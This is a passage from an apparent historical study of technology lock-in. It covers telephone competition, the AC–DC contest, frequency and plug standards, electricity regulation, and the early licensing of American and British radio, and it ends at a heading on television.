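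Customers won more freedom that same year, when a federal appeals court overruled the FCC on the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so others in the room could not hear the conversation. AT&T had banned it under a rule against attaching equipment the company had not supplied, and the FCC had backed the ban. The court reasoned that customers could use their telephones in ways that helped them and did not harm the public. In 1968 the FCC struck down AT&T's general ban on outside equipment in a case about the Carterfone, a device that linked telephones to two-way radios.

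Microwave transmission was a bigger threat to the monopoly. It carried calls by radio between towers, so a new company could build a long-distance route without laying cable all the way. In 1959 the FCC allowed large organizations to build microwave links for their own use. In 1963 a small firm called MCI applied to sell private-line service between Chicago and St. Louis, and in 1969 the FCC approved it by four votes to three. AT&T kept its long-distance prices high, partly to hold down local rates, so a newcomer on a busy route could charge less.

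MCI still needed Bell's local exchanges to reach its customers, much as the independents had needed connections sixty years earlier. This time the courts and the Justice Department were more willing to intervene. MCI sued AT&T in 1974, accusing it of obstructing connections, and the department filed its own antitrust case that November. In 1977 a federal appeals court overruled the FCC's attempt to stop MCI from selling ordinary long-distance calls.

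AT&T's position had hardly changed by the start of 1981, when the Bell companies served 81% of the country's 180 million telephones, according to NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. King had given almost exactly the same share in 1922.

In January 1982 AT&T agreed to a new consent decree that required it to give up its local telephone companies. On 1 January 1984 those companies became seven regional firms, which had to offer every long-distance company the same quality of connection. AT&T kept its long-distance and manufacturing businesses. The one-company settlement had lasted 45 to 48 years when the FCC licensed MCI, and 60 to 63 years when AT&T was broken up. Local service remained largely a monopoly until the Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened it to competition.

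## Electricity: current, frequency, plugs and ownership

Electricity supply, like the telephone, began with private companies wiring one district at a time, and most places ended up with a single supplier in each area. Besides ownership, people had to choose the type of current, its frequency and the shape of the plug. Engineers had mostly settled on alternating current for long-distance power by the mid-1890s. But Southern California used a different frequency from most of the United States until 1948, and countries still use different plugs.

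Both timelines start with Thomas Edison, who showed his electric lamps to the public at Menlo Park, New Jersey, at the end of 1879. According to ETHW's *Edison and Pearl Street*, his New York company won the city's permission to lay wires in the streets in April 1881. Its Pearl Street station began serving customers in September 1882.

### Why transformers cut losses

Pearl Street supplied direct current, which always flows the same way, at 110 volts. *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems and the Persistence of Direct Current* (Millard, 1992) explains that Edison kept the voltage low because higher voltages made his lamps unsteady and shocks more dangerous. At 110 volts, though, sending current more than about a mile did not pay, so each station had to be near its customers.

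Alternating current reverses direction many times a second. George Westinghouse, an inventor and manufacturer from Pittsburgh, opened his first commercial alternating-current system in Buffalo in 1886. It could reach more distant customers because its voltage was easy to change.

A power line delivers power equal to its voltage times its current, but it loses power as heat equal to its resistance times the square of the current, as The Roots of Progress' *Why AC won the Electricity Wars* explains. For the same power delivered, raising the voltage tenfold cuts the current to a tenth and the loss to a hundredth.

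Suppose a district one mile from the station needs 11,000 watts, enough for something over a hundred lamps of the period.

| | At 110 volts | At 1,100 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 100 amps | 10 amps |
| Power wasted if the wires have a resistance of 0.1 ohm | 1,000 watts | 10 watts |
| Copper needed to keep the waste at 1,000 watts | about 16 tonnes | about 160 kilograms |

In 1888, when copper cost 20 cents a pound, the heavy wires would have cost nearly $7,000 and the light ones about $70. Doubling the length of a line quadruples the copper it needs, because the wire must also have twice the cross-section to keep the loss the same.

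1,100 volts was too high for home use, so the voltage had to come down again before it reached the customer. A transformer does this with two coils of wire around one iron core. Alternating current in the first coil makes the core's magnetism rise and fall, which drives a current in the second coil. If the first coil has 1,000 turns and the second has 100, the voltage falls to a tenth and the current rises tenfold. Swapping the coils raises the voltage instead. Direct current produces steady magnetism, which drives no current in the second coil, so Edison's engineers had no comparable device.

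### How alternating current won the long-distance market

By the end of 1887 Westinghouse had 68 alternating-current stations and Edison had 121 direct-current ones. Edison told the financier Henry Villard that alternating current was "not worth the attention of practical men", but he responded with a safety campaign against it. His laboratory killed dogs, calves and horses with high-voltage alternating current, and his company worked with an engineer, Harold Brown, to press for laws limiting the voltage of supply lines. A strict limit would have removed most of alternating current's advantage, but the campaign failed to win one in the United States. Public fear still had some effect, and Millard writes that safety rules slowed alternating current in North America and stopped its spread in Britain.

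In 1892 financiers merged Edison's company with Thomson-Houston, a competitor that made equipment for both direct and alternating current, to form General Electric (GE). *The Old GE, 1886-1986* (Wise, 2024) argues that the financiers mainly wanted to stop the prices of light bulbs and streetcar motors from falling. But the merger also removed the last large American manufacturer committed to direct current, and the new company quickly began making alternating-current equipment.

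Alternating current still lacked a good motor. In 1888 Westinghouse had bought Nikola Tesla's patents on an induction motor that runs on polyphase power, meaning two or three alternating currents whose peaks arrive at slightly different times. Westinghouse's team could not make the motor practical at first, and he suspended the work in 1890. European firms made faster progress. In 1891 AEG of Germany and Oerlikon of Switzerland sent polyphase power 111 miles from Lauffen to an exhibition in Frankfurt, when most lines were less than five miles long.

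The company developing Niagara Falls was meanwhile deciding how to send its power to customers. It held a competition in 1890 that drew fifteen plans, and people suggested methods including wire cables, water pressure and compressed air. No plan won first prize. George Westinghouse himself recommended compressed air.

The Niagara company announced its choice of polyphase alternating current on 6 May 1893. That year Westinghouse supplied the lighting for the Chicago world's fair, where it and GE both exhibited polyphase systems. A 40% tariff and the cost of shipping ruled out the European manufacturers, and Westinghouse won the contract for Niagara's generators. The Niagara company wanted two competing suppliers, so it gave GE the contract for the 22-mile line to Buffalo.

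### The rotary converter

Niagara generated alternating current, but many of its customers needed direct current. The first was an aluminium maker less than a mile away, which used it to extract the metal. In Buffalo, the power was mainly used for streetcars with direct-current motors. Supplying these customers required equipment to convert alternating current to direct current, which already existed.

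One way to turn alternating current into direct current is to have an alternating-current motor drive a direct-current generator. In 1887 the inventor Charles Bradley combined the motor and generator in one machine, the rotary converter. Alternating current enters its spinning part through sliding contacts, and a commutator, a kind of rotating switch, delivers direct current.

Bradley's lawyer thought the idea too obvious to patent, but the lawyer's partner applied anyway and got the patent. Thomson-Houston bought it in 1890, so GE owned it after the merger. Benjamin Lamme, Westinghouse's leading designer, then developed better converters but learned that a rival held the rights.

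GE in turn needed Westinghouse's Tesla patents. In 1896, after four years of litigation, the two companies agreed to share about 300 patents, which let both sell complete systems. They also set up a joint board to enforce the patents against smaller manufacturers. Under pressure from the board's lawsuits, the Walker company merged with Westinghouse, and a firm founded by William Stanley, who had developed Westinghouse's transformers, merged with GE.

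Converters let a utility generate alternating current in one large station and turn its old direct-current stations into substations, while customers kept their existing lamps, motors and elevators. According to Millard, these mixed systems dominated electricity supply in the early twentieth century. Direct-current motors started better under heavy loads and gave finer speed control, so streetcar and elevator operators had good reason to keep them.

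New York's utility stopped expanding its direct-current network in 1928 but still had more than 4,600 direct-current customers when it began phasing out the service in January 1998. Con Edison's *2007 Annual Report* lists the conversion of the last of these customers among that year's highlights.

### Did physics decide?

The Roots of Progress argues that direct current was "doomed from the start" by physics and economics. Rafael Bonchang, in an interview for GE, similarly says it lost because engineers had no good way to raise its voltage for bulk transmission, while Westinghouse's engineers had practical transformers for alternating current. Physics World adds that alternating current could serve every use of electricity, and considers the contest over by the time the Niagara power plant opened in 1895.

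David and Bunn (1991), in *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux*, give more weight to the converter, which they say influenced how alternating current expanded and displaced direct current in the United States between 1890 and 1910. Guinnane and Wright (2023), in *Paul Allen David*, a memoir of the economic historian, write that, in this account, the timing of the converter's arrival was critical to the American arrangement, which differed from those in Britain and on the Continent.

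The argument is plausible. Without a converter, a company with a direct-current network would have had to stay small or replace all its customers' equipment at once. The converter let such companies expand with alternating current straight away, and probably left engineers with less reason to improve direct-current transmission. Some still did, including the Swiss engineer René Thury, who reached high voltages by connecting generators in series. His line between Moûtiers and Lyon ran from 1906 into the 1930s.

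Physics explains the choice of alternating current for carrying power over long distances better than chance does. When chance decides between two nearly equal technologies, different countries tend to end up with different winners, as they did with frequencies and plugs. But countries with very different firms, laws and patents all built their grids on alternating current. In terms of Arthur's model, most buyers of long-distance power already preferred alternating current, so the order in which they arrived mattered little.

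The gateway does more to explain how long direct current lasted in cities, but politics also mattered, most obviously in London. In 1888 Sebastian Ferranti built a station at Deptford to supply a million lamps at 10,000 volts. The London municipalities kept their own small, expensive systems, so he never got the market he needed.

In *Networks of Power* (1983), the historian Thomas Hughes wrote that electrical systems gain "momentum", and so resist change, as they accumulate machines, trained engineers, companies and investors that all depend on continuing in the same direction. Outsiders can easily influence a small system but need strong pressure to change a large one. Momentum is a looser idea than lock-in because it allows for gradual change. It fits the 600-volt direct-current supply for streetcars, which both America and Europe adopted in the late nineteenth century and found hard to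 change in the twentieth.

Bocquet (2006) objects that Hughes often traces the growth of networks to the careers of great inventors and entrepreneurs, and gives too little weight to social and institutional causes. The Deptford case supports this criticism, since Ferranti had the right technology and still lost to local politics.

### Fifty and sixty cycles

The frequency of an alternating current is the number of complete cycles it makes each second, measured in hertz (Hz). A generator's frequency equals its number of pairs of magnetic poles times its turns per second. Neidhöfer (2011), in *50-Hz frequency*, shows that many early frequencies followed from the machines firms were building. Westinghouse's first generator had four pairs of poles and turned 2,000 times a minute, which gave 133⅓ Hz. The Lauffen generator had 16 pairs and turned 150 times a minute, which gave 40 Hz. Oerlikon ran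 the same type of machine for its own factory at 187.5 turns a minute, which gave 50 Hz.

Engineers then looked for a frequency that would suit several uses. Lamps needed at least 42 Hz to avoid visible flicker, transformers were lighter and cheaper at 60 Hz or more, and large motors and converters worked best at about 25 Hz. Steinmetz Decoded, an online edition of writings by GE's chief consulting engineer, Charles Steinmetz, explains that the surface of a converter's commutator has to travel from one contact to the next in half a cycle, which is 1/50 of a second at 25 Hz but only 1/120 at 60 Hz, and that there are limits to how fast it can safely move.

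Niagara's first generators ran at 25 Hz, partly to suit the speed of the turbines. Many American utilities used 25 Hz for transmission and converters, and 60 Hz for almost everything else. In *The technical story of the frequencies*, Lamme (1918) still saw an apparent need for both, but by about 1919, 25 Hz was slowly losing ground to 60 Hz.

Europe converged on 50 Hz, which Oerlikon and AEG both favoured and which had become customary in much of the Continent by 1900. Neidhöfer suggests that engineers needed a compromise above 42 Hz and took the next multiple of ten. He could not confirm a popular theory that they chose 50 because it belongs to a metric series of preferred numbers.

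Official standards came much later. The German engineers' association recommended both 25 and 50 Hz in 1902, dropped 25 from a revision that took effect in 1914, and made 50 Hz the standard in 1930. London had 31 separate supply systems using eight frequencies in 1914, while Berlin and Hamburg each had a single supply company. Neidhöfer concludes that having fewer manufacturers made it easier to agree.

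Towns with unusual frequencies gradually became isolated. Heilbronn in Germany stayed at 40 Hz until 1925 and could not expand into the surrounding 50 Hz area. Geneva's 46 Hz station ran on its own until it closed in 1943.

### Southern California changes over

Southern California had used 50 Hz since the 1890s, while most of the country used 60. Los Angeles's city utility switched to 60 Hz in 1936 to take power from Hoover Dam, according to Water and Power Associates' *Mystery History Answers (April, 2015)* (2015). The region's large private supplier, Southern California Edison, stayed at 50 Hz for another twelve years.

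The California Public Utilities Commission (1949) records that it authorized the company's changeover in July 1945 and ordered it in September 1946. The company had to pay the reasonable cost of adapting customers' equipment. This was a large task. For example, an electric clock that kept time by counting cycles would gain twelve minutes every hour on the new supply.

*A system frequency change* (Tice, Kroneberg and colleagues, 1948), a paper by the company's engineers, puts the number of customers at 700,000. Gizmodo gives 765,000 and reports that the company converted them in nine stages over three years, finishing in October 1948. The company adapted or exchanged 475,000 clocks, 380,000 lighting fixtures and 58,000 refrigerators. The conversion cost $34.4 million, about $45 per customer and more than a third of a year's revenue.

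This is good evidence that even a large installed base can switch to a new standard. One company owned the network, one regulator could order the change, and neighbouring systems already used 60 Hz.

Japan still runs on two frequencies, 50 Hz in the northeast and 60 Hz in the southwest. American equipment had already brought 60 Hz to the country when a Tokyo company bought 50 Hz generators from AEG in 1896. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, the Tokyo utility was initially short of about ten gigawatts. The west had power to spare, but the converters joining the two halves could carry only about one gigawatt, and the Tokyo area had rolling blackouts. Japan has since built more converters, which cost far less than changing half the country's equipment.

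Brazil and Paraguay used converters as a gateway between their two frequencies when they built the Itaipu dam on their border. Half the dam's generators run at 60 Hz for Brazil and half at 50 Hz for Paraguay. Paraguay could not use most of its share, so converters turned the surplus into direct current. Two lines carried it about 800 kilometres to São Paulo, where other converters turned it into 60 Hz alternating current.

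### Plugs

Early appliances often drew power from lamp sockets because companies had wired houses for lighting. As portable appliances spread, manufacturers designed separate plugs, and national standards bodies and safety regulators chose among them. Harvey Hubbell patented an American design in 1904, and German makers developed an earthed plug in the 1920s. In Britain, the work of a wartime committee planning post-war housing led to the rectangular-pin plug of 1947. Each plug has its own fuse, so builders could save copper by putting many sockets on one circuit.

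The IEC published its international plug standard in 1986, almost forty years after the British design. Brazil and South Africa are its best-known adopters, but Brazil changed the size of the pins, so its plugs do not match the standard exactly. In most other countries, the sockets already installed were an obstacle to adopting it.

Generators on one alternating-current network must run at the same frequency, so a utility that used a different one lost more as its neighbours connected their networks. Different plugs never caused a similar problem, because manufacturers could fit a different plug for each country and travellers could use adaptors. In 1963 European standards makers introduced a slim two-pin plug for small appliances that fits most sockets on the Continent. These cheap workarounds reduced the pressure to unify and helped to keep the national designs in use.

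### Regulated monopoly in the United States

American cities often gave franchises to several electricity companies at once. Chicago Edison was one of many small, unprofitable firms in its area when Samuel Insull, Thomas Edison's former secretary, left GE to run it in 1892.

Insull saw that much of the cost of electricity came from equipment that had to be paid for even when it was idle. A station that can produce 1,000 kilowatts might cost $30,000 a year in interest and upkeep. If it serves only evening lighting and runs at full power for two hours a day, that cost comes to about 4.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. If streetcars and factories keep it running at full power for eight hours a day, the cost falls to about one cent. A company with many kinds of customers could therefore charge less than its smaller rivals.

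Insull built larger stations, one with a 5-megawatt steam turbine that started up in 1903, and bought up his competitors. By 1907 his merged company, Commonwealth Edison, supplied nearly all of Chicago.

In 1898, as president of the industry's trade association, Insull called for states to regulate electricity rates and give each company exclusive rights to its area. Many of his colleagues disliked the idea. Insull saw state commissions as protection from city councils, which could license a competitor or take over the supply themselves. New York and Wisconsin gave commissions power over electricity companies in 1907, the year Vail proposed a similar bargain for telephones. More than thirty states had commissions by 1916.

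Regulation did not end municipal ownership. More than 3,000 American towns had their own electricity systems in the early 1920s, and about 2,000 public systems remain. Public and private ownership have both survived, like the lasting mixtures in Pierson's urn, so the choice between them has stayed open.

The next dispute was over holding companies, which own controlling shares in other companies. An investor with half the shares of a company that owns half of a utility can control the utility for a quarter of the price of all its shares. Adding another holding company in between cuts that to an eighth. By 1932 eight holding-company groups controlled nearly three-quarters of the privately owned industry. Insull's group collapsed that year.

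Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which broke up groups that spread across unconnected regions. A Senate motion to remove the break-up clause, which would have made the law much weaker, failed by one vote, and the House forced a compromise. The Supreme Court upheld the clause in 1946.

### Britain: local control, then a national grid

Parliament passed the Electric Lighting Act in 1882, as soon as the first public stations opened. The Act let companies and local councils apply to supply an area, and gave councils the right to buy out a company after 21 years for the value of its equipment, with nothing for expected profits. Few investors would accept those terms, and Parliament extended the period to 42 years in 1888. Councils kept the right to buy, and supply areas continued to follow municipal boundaries that were too small for efficient stations.

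A government plan in 1919 would have let new regional authorities force suppliers to combine, but the House of Lords removed the compulsory part. The Electricity (Supply) Act of 1926 left local networks with their owners and created the Central Electricity Board to build a national grid at 50 Hz. The board directed the most efficient stations and sold their power to local suppliers. Areas on other frequencies had to convert, and Britain finished this only after the Second World War.

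Parliament then voted to nationalize the industry. More than 500 council and company undertakings passed to the state on 1 April 1948.

### When each window closed

| Choice | Closing date | Demonstration clock | Service clock | When it reopened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current for long-distance transmission, United States | 1892–1896 | 13–17 years | 10–14 years | From the 1950s |
| Current for city supply, New York | 1928 | 49 years | 46 years | Still settled |
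| Frequency, Germany | 1900–1914 | 21–35 years | 18–32 years | Still settled |
| Frequency, United States | 1919–1948 | 40–69 years | 37–66 years | Still settled |
| Plugs, Britain | 1947 | 68 years | 65 years | Still settled |
| Plugs, worldwide | None | – | – | – |
| Regulated local monopoly, United States | 1907–1916 | 28–37 years | 25–34 years | 1978 |
| Limits on holding companies, United States | 1935–1946 | 56–67 years | 53–64 years | 2005 |
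| Councils' right to buy out companies, Britain | 1882 | 3 years | Under 1 year | 1947 |
| National or local ownership, Britain | 1948 | 69 years | 66 years | 1990 |

The range of lock-in dates for long-distance current runs from the merger that formed GE to the patent pool. Germany's frequency locked in in 1900 if judged by common practice, or in 1914 if judged by the withdrawal of 25 Hz. The earlier date for American frequency treats Southern California as a regional exception. Measuring the frequency periods from 1886, when alternating-current supply began, shortens the first by seven years and the second by four.

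High-voltage direct current returned once electronic converters could do what transformers had done for alternating current. Sweden opened a commercial link to the island of Gotland in 1954, and in 2013 GE won a contract for a converter platform to bring German offshore wind power ashore. In the United States, a 1978 law reopened power generation by requiring utilities to buy from certain independent producers. Congress repealed the holding-company act in 2005.

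Unruh, in *Understanding Carbon lock in*, uses electricity generation to illustrate how public and private institutions can reinforce a technology's lock-in. The British government reopened the choice of technology when it sold its electricity industry in 1990 and 1991. Winskel (1998) shows in *Privatisation and Technological Change* that every new power station the new owners chose was a gas-fired plant of a type Britain had never used, and that they cancelled all proposals for coal and nuclear plants.

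## Radio broadcasting in the United States and Britain

Telephone and electricity companies had to run wires to every customer, but a radio station needed only a transmitter. Hundreds of American stations opened within about two years of the first regular service in November 1920, and commercial networks funded by advertising soon dominated broadcasting. Britain allowed only one broadcaster when its service began in 1922, and turned it into a public corporation just over four years later. Both countries had the same equipment, so the difference came from law, money and the order in which each country made its decisions.

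### The American station boom

A few experimenters had already transmitted speech by 1915, when a transmitter in San Jose, California, sent phonograph music to receivers in San Francisco. Regular broadcasting began on 2 November 1920, when KDKA in Pittsburgh announced the results of the presidential election. Its owner, Westinghouse, wanted to sell radio sets, and programmes gave people a reason to buy them.

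The economist Thomas Hazlett (1990), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, reproduces monthly counts of American stations.

| End of month | Stations |
|---|---|
| December 1921 | 28 |
| March 1922 | 137 |
| June 1922 | 382 |
| September 1922 | 524 |
| December 1922 | 576 |

The number of stations then stayed between about 520 and 600 until at least mid-1924. At first nearly all of them had to share one frequency, 833 kilohertz, because the Commerce Department had set aside only that one for broadcasting. Stations in the same city took turns, but their broadcasts sometimes overlapped.

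The Commerce Department had little power to keep stations off the air. The Radio Act of 1912, written for radio telegraphy, gave the secretary of commerce no grounds for choosing between applicants. In 1923 a federal appeals court ruled that the secretary, Herbert Hoover, could not refuse a licence, though he could choose a station's frequency and hours. That year he spread broadcasting over about 70 channels and gave the clearer ones to larger firms such as AT&T and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). When those channels filled up, he stopped issuing licences despite the ruling.

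Newcomers then had to buy an existing station to get its channel, and the department approved the transfers. The *Chicago Tribune* bought one in 1924 for $50,000. The Chicago Federation of Labor, a group of trade unions, applied for a free licence instead, and the department replied in January 1926 that it had none left. A civil liberties lawyer told Congress that the unions would have had to pay $250,000 for a station.

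In the mid-1920s it was still unclear how broadcasting would pay for itself. Non-profit groups ran almost a third of American stations, according to the media historian Robert McChesney's Graham Spry Fund lecture, *The Mythology of Commercial Broadcasting and the Contemporary Crisis of Public Broadcasting* (1997). Most of the others existed to publicize their owners' main business.

AT&T tried to run radio like a telephone service. Its New York station, WEAF, rented time to anyone who would pay, and in August 1922 it broadcast its first paid talk, which promoted apartments in Queens. AT&T also linked stations by long-distance telephone wire so they could carry the same programme, and kept its best wires from rivals. RCA and its partners, General Electric and Westinghouse, disputed AT&T's rights under the patent agreements between the companies.

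AT&T and RCA settled their dispute in 1926. AT&T left broadcasting and sold its station WEAF to RCA for $1 million, of which $800,000 was for the station's frequency. RCA agreed to lease AT&T's wires and, with its two partners, founded the National Broadcasting Company (NBC), which began network service that November. A second network, soon known as CBS, followed in 1927.

### Courts, property rights and the Radio Act

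The Commerce Department lost its remaining control of radio in 1926. Zenith, a maker of radio sets, had moved its Chicago station to a frequency reserved for Canada. In April a federal court ruled that Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover had no power over frequencies or hours, and on 8 July the acting attorney general agreed. Stations could now choose their own frequency, power and schedule. By December about 75 new stations had joined the crowded band, and a similar number had changed frequency.

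A Chicago court case suggested a way to restore order without a regulator. WGN, the *Tribune*'s station, had built an audience at 990 kilohertz. In September 1926 another Chicago station moved to within 40 kilohertz of it, and the *Tribune* sued. The other station argued that 40 kilohertz was enough separation and that any interference came from listeners' poor receivers. In November the judge ruled for the *Tribune* in a decision known as *Oak Leaves*. He reasoned that WGN had acquired a right to its frequency by using it first, and he ordered the other station to stay at least 50 kilohertz away.

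Hazlett argues that rulings like this could have solved the problem. Once each station had a right that courts would enforce, owners could keep trading frequencies, and no official would have to decide who deserved one. Coase had claimed in a 1959 article that Congress chose licensing because it misunderstood interference. Hazlett replies that Congress understood it well and stepped in before the courts could create private property in the airwaves. Licensing protected established stations from newcomers and gave politicians influence over the stations. He also suspects that Hoover let the disorder grow to force Congress to act. In a reply to a critic, *Oak Leaves and the Origins of the 1927 Radio Act* (1998), he adds that the Chicago ruling helped push Congress towards a licensing law.

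Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, agree that Congress knew about the alternative but think it had a better reason to reject it. Legislators feared that a few owners would control political speech. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas pointed out that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, competitors could still start new ones, but nobody could add stations once the frequencies ran out. The new law also barred foreigners from holding licences, which is hard to explain as a favour to station owners because it reduced the number of possible buyers for their stations.

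Moss and Fein's account fits the debates better, though the outcome did suit the established stations. The timing also counts against giving *Oak Leaves* too much weight. Early in 1926, months before the ruling, Senator Robert Howell of Nebraska had proposed making broadcasters give up any claim to own a frequency. He wanted to bring such claims into the open "now, and not 25 years from now". This is a rare case of legislators avoiding Collingridge's dilemma, because they acted against an effect they could foresee while broadcasting was only about five years old.

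The Radio Act, which President Coolidge signed on 23 February 1927, created a Federal Radio Commission that could grant short-term licences when they served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Act also banned joint ownership of radio and wire systems, with AT&T in mind. Private ownership of frequencies had been a realistic possibility for only a few years, and the decision against it has lasted. Hazlett points out in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* that Congress did not let regulators auction any wireless licences until 1993, and even then excluded radio and television stations.

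The Act might also have protected non-profit stations. The Senate's version gave priority to land-grant colleges, which states had founded with the help of federal land. Negotiators from the two chambers dropped the clause because religious bodies and many other groups were asking for the same treatment.

### General Order 40

The commission reorganized the whole broadcast band in General Order 40, which it issued on 30 August 1928 and put into effect on 11 November. The order, printed in the Radio Service Bulletin's *General Orders of the Federal Radio Commission* (1928), spaced frequencies 10 kilohertz apart and gave each of five zones of the country eight frequencies for its most important stations. On these clear channels, one station could broadcast over long distances at night without interference. Other stations had to share frequencies, often broadcasting for only a few hours a day.

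The commission briefly considered limiting the networks. A second order, in September 1928, would have stopped clear-channel stations within 300 miles of each other from carrying the same programme for more than an hour each evening, with some exceptions. The commission postponed the order five times and repealed it in December 1929.

Non-profit stations did badly under the new system. *Radio Channels for College Stations* (1931), an article in the reformers' bulletin *Education by Radio*, reports that the number of educational stations fell from 105 in 1926 to 58 in 1931. It attributes the drop to the commission's quotas, which limited how much broadcasting each state and zone could have. A station that raised its power from 5,000 watts to 50,000 used no more of the quota, so big stations could grow while the commission turned away small ones because their zone was full.

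McChesney describes 1928 as the year the airwaves effectively passed to NBC, CBS and their advertisers. Commercial broadcasting matured over the next five years, as did opposition to it among educators, religious groups, trade unions and civil libertarians.

### The Wagner–Hatfield amendment

The reformers' best chance in Congress came on 15 May 1934, during the Senate debate on the bill that created the Federal Communications Commission. Senators Robert Wagner of New York and Henry Hatfield of West Virginia proposed an amendment that would have cancelled every broadcasting licence and reserved a quarter of all capacity for educational, religious, agricultural, labour, cooperative and similar non-profit groups. These groups would have received frequencies as good as the commercial ones and could have sold enough airtime to cover their costs. The amendment gave the commission 90 days to make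 these changes, but Wagner extended the deadline to six months during the debate.

According to the Congressional Record (1934), Wagner said that commercial stations had 98% of broadcasting and non-profit ones only 2%. Clarence Dill of Washington, who managed the bill, replied that many commercial stations also carried educational programmes. He counted 63 non-profit stations, none with more than 5,000 watts. A large station cost $100,000 to $200,000 to build and about the same to run each year, so he expected the new non-profit stations to sell most of their best hours to advertisers. He also asked how anyone would divide the quarter reserved for non-profit stations among Catholics, Protestants, Jews, farmers, unions and colleges.

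Dill disputed the charge that the commission had starved educators of frequencies. Educational institutions had made 81 applications for better facilities between 1927 and the start of 1932. The commission granted 32 in full and 27 in part, and refused ten. Those figures leave out colleges that had already given up. Money was a problem too. Dill said North Dakota's educational station had closed because it could not afford to continue.

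The Senate rejected the amendment by 42 votes to 23, with 31 senators not voting. It would have passed the Senate if ten of its opponents had switched sides, though the House would still have had to agree. The bill instead required the new commission to study fixed shares for non-profit broadcasting. The National Association of Broadcasters' *NAB Reports* (1934) covered the hearings, which opened that October. In January 1935 the commission advised Congress against fixed shares.

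### Was the American outcome open until 1934?

McChesney's *Freedom of the Press for Whom?* dates the critical juncture for American radio to 1925–1935, while the 1997 lecture starts it in 1926. McChesney argues that in the early 1930s nobody yet thought of commercial broadcasting as the natural American system, and that almost everyone disliked radio advertising. Critics of commercial radio came from both parties, and the networks feared that listeners would leave if good non-commercial stations were available. He thinks the reformers lost because the broadcasting lobby had corrupted the policy process. He also suspects that they would have had a better chance at the end of the 1930s, when the labour movement was stronger and more hostile to commercial radio.

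Some of the Senate debate supports him. Simeon Fess of Ohio complained of "the pollution of the air for commercial purposes" and had once proposed reserving 15% of airtime for education, although he voted against this amendment.

Canada is better evidence. It had private stations in the 1920s, and NBC and CBS already had affiliates in Montreal and Toronto. A royal commission recommended a public system in 1929, and the Canadian Radio League, founded by Graham Spry and Alan Plaunt, campaigned for it. Parliament voted to nationalize broadcasting in 1932, so a country with commercial stations could still change course four years after General Order 40. However, supporters of the public system could appeal to fear of American domination, and Canada never found the money to buy out all its private stations, which later became powerful again.

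The case for an earlier date rests on what had happened by 1934. In *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, Hazlett (2014) notes that Congress re-enacted the whole 1927 law in 1934, and he infers that it was content with the results. Change had also become much more disruptive. In 1927 a preference for colleges would have affected few people's investments. By 1934 the commission would have had to take capacity from some 600 stations that already had advertisers and audiences. Wallace White of Maine, who had helped to write the 1927 Act, said the amendment would go through American radio "like a tornado".

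The law left more room for change than the industry did. Licences lasted only six months, and applicants had to waive any claim to keep their frequency. In principle, the commission could have reassigned every frequency twice a year, but it showed little interest in doing so.

The reformers were divided as well. A week before the vote, a conference organized by the National Committee on Education by Radio heard about the amendment but called for further study.

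Under the closing rule, the question the Senate voted on, whether non-profit stations would get a large guaranteed share of capacity, closed in 1934. The non-profit stations had serious backers, including the National Education Association, but they lost. The larger question of whether commercial networks would dominate at all was probably settled by the end of 1928. Even the amendment would have left the networks three-quarters of the capacity, and Congress never came close to replacing them with an American BBC.

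Later reformers mostly tried to regulate commercial stations. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes the Blue Book, a 1946 Federal Communications Commission report that would have made licences depend partly on public-affairs programmes. Broadcasters fought it with accusations of communism, and it had little effect. Educational stations eventually got reserved frequencies, but on the new FM band.

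### Britain

The British Post Office, unlike Hoover, could refuse a wireless licence, and under an Act of 1904 nobody could transmit without one. Officials had watched the American boom and wanted to avoid the same interference. When several radio manufacturers asked to broadcast in 1922, the Post Office pressed them to work together. They first split into two groups, but in October agreed to form a single British Broadcasting Company. According to Coase, the Post Office wanted one company mainly to avoid choosing between manufacturers. The argument that a monopoly was better for listeners came later.

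Anyone in Britain with a receiver had to buy a ten-shilling annual licence. The British Broadcasting Company received half the fee, plus a royalty on each set its members sold. Many people avoided the royalty by building their own sets, and some did not buy a licence at all. A government committee under Sir Frederick Sykes examined the problem in 1923 and recommended replacing the royalties with a larger share of the licence fee. It also advised against relying on advertising. American listeners paid no licence fee, so stations there needed other sources of income.

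A second committee, under the Earl of Crawford, recommended in 1926 that a public corporation should take over. The government agreed, and the shareholders got their money back. By the time the royal charter took effect on 1 January 1927, about two million people had bought licences. This change was much easier than the one the US Senate considered in 1934, because the government had to deal with only one company, whose owners profited from selling radio sets and not from the programmes.

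Advertisers pressed the BBC to accept commercials in the early 1930s but won little public support, and in 1936 a committee under Lord Ullswater backed the existing system. Some advertisers bought time on stations in Normandy and Luxembourg that broadcast to Britain in English. Parliament ended the BBC's television monopoly first, and a commercial service opened in September 1955. Unlicensed stations on ships attracted millions of listeners in the 1960s, but the BBC's radio monopoly lasted until October 1973, when the first legal commercial station on the mainland began broadcasting.

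### When each window closed

| Choice | Closing date | Demonstration clock | Service clock | When it reopened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: private property in frequencies or public licences | 1927 | 12 years | 6 years | Still settled for broadcasting |
| United States: commercial dominance or a large non-profit share | 1928–1934 | 13–19 years | 8–13 years | Still settled |
| Britain: one broadcaster or several | 1922 | Under 3 years | Closed before service began | 1955 (television), 1973 (radio) |
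| Britain: private or public ownership | 1927 | Nearly 7 years | Just over 4 years | 1955 (television), 1973 (radio) |

The demonstration clock starts with the San Jose broadcasts of 1915 for the United States and with Marconi's Chelmsford tests of 1920 for Britain. Starting both in 1915 would add about five years to the British demonstration figures and leave the service clocks unchanged.

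## Television and FM radio: standards set by regulators

A radio set of the 1920s could pick up any station within range, but a television set works only with pictures sent in the format its maker designed it for. The format fixes how many horizontal lines make up each picture and how often the set redraws them. Few people would buy sets until someone chose a format, and in Britain and the United States public bodies made that choice. The American regulator, the FCC, later faced similar choices about FM radio, colour television and AM stereo, when the public already owned much more equipment.

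### Choosing before the public had sets

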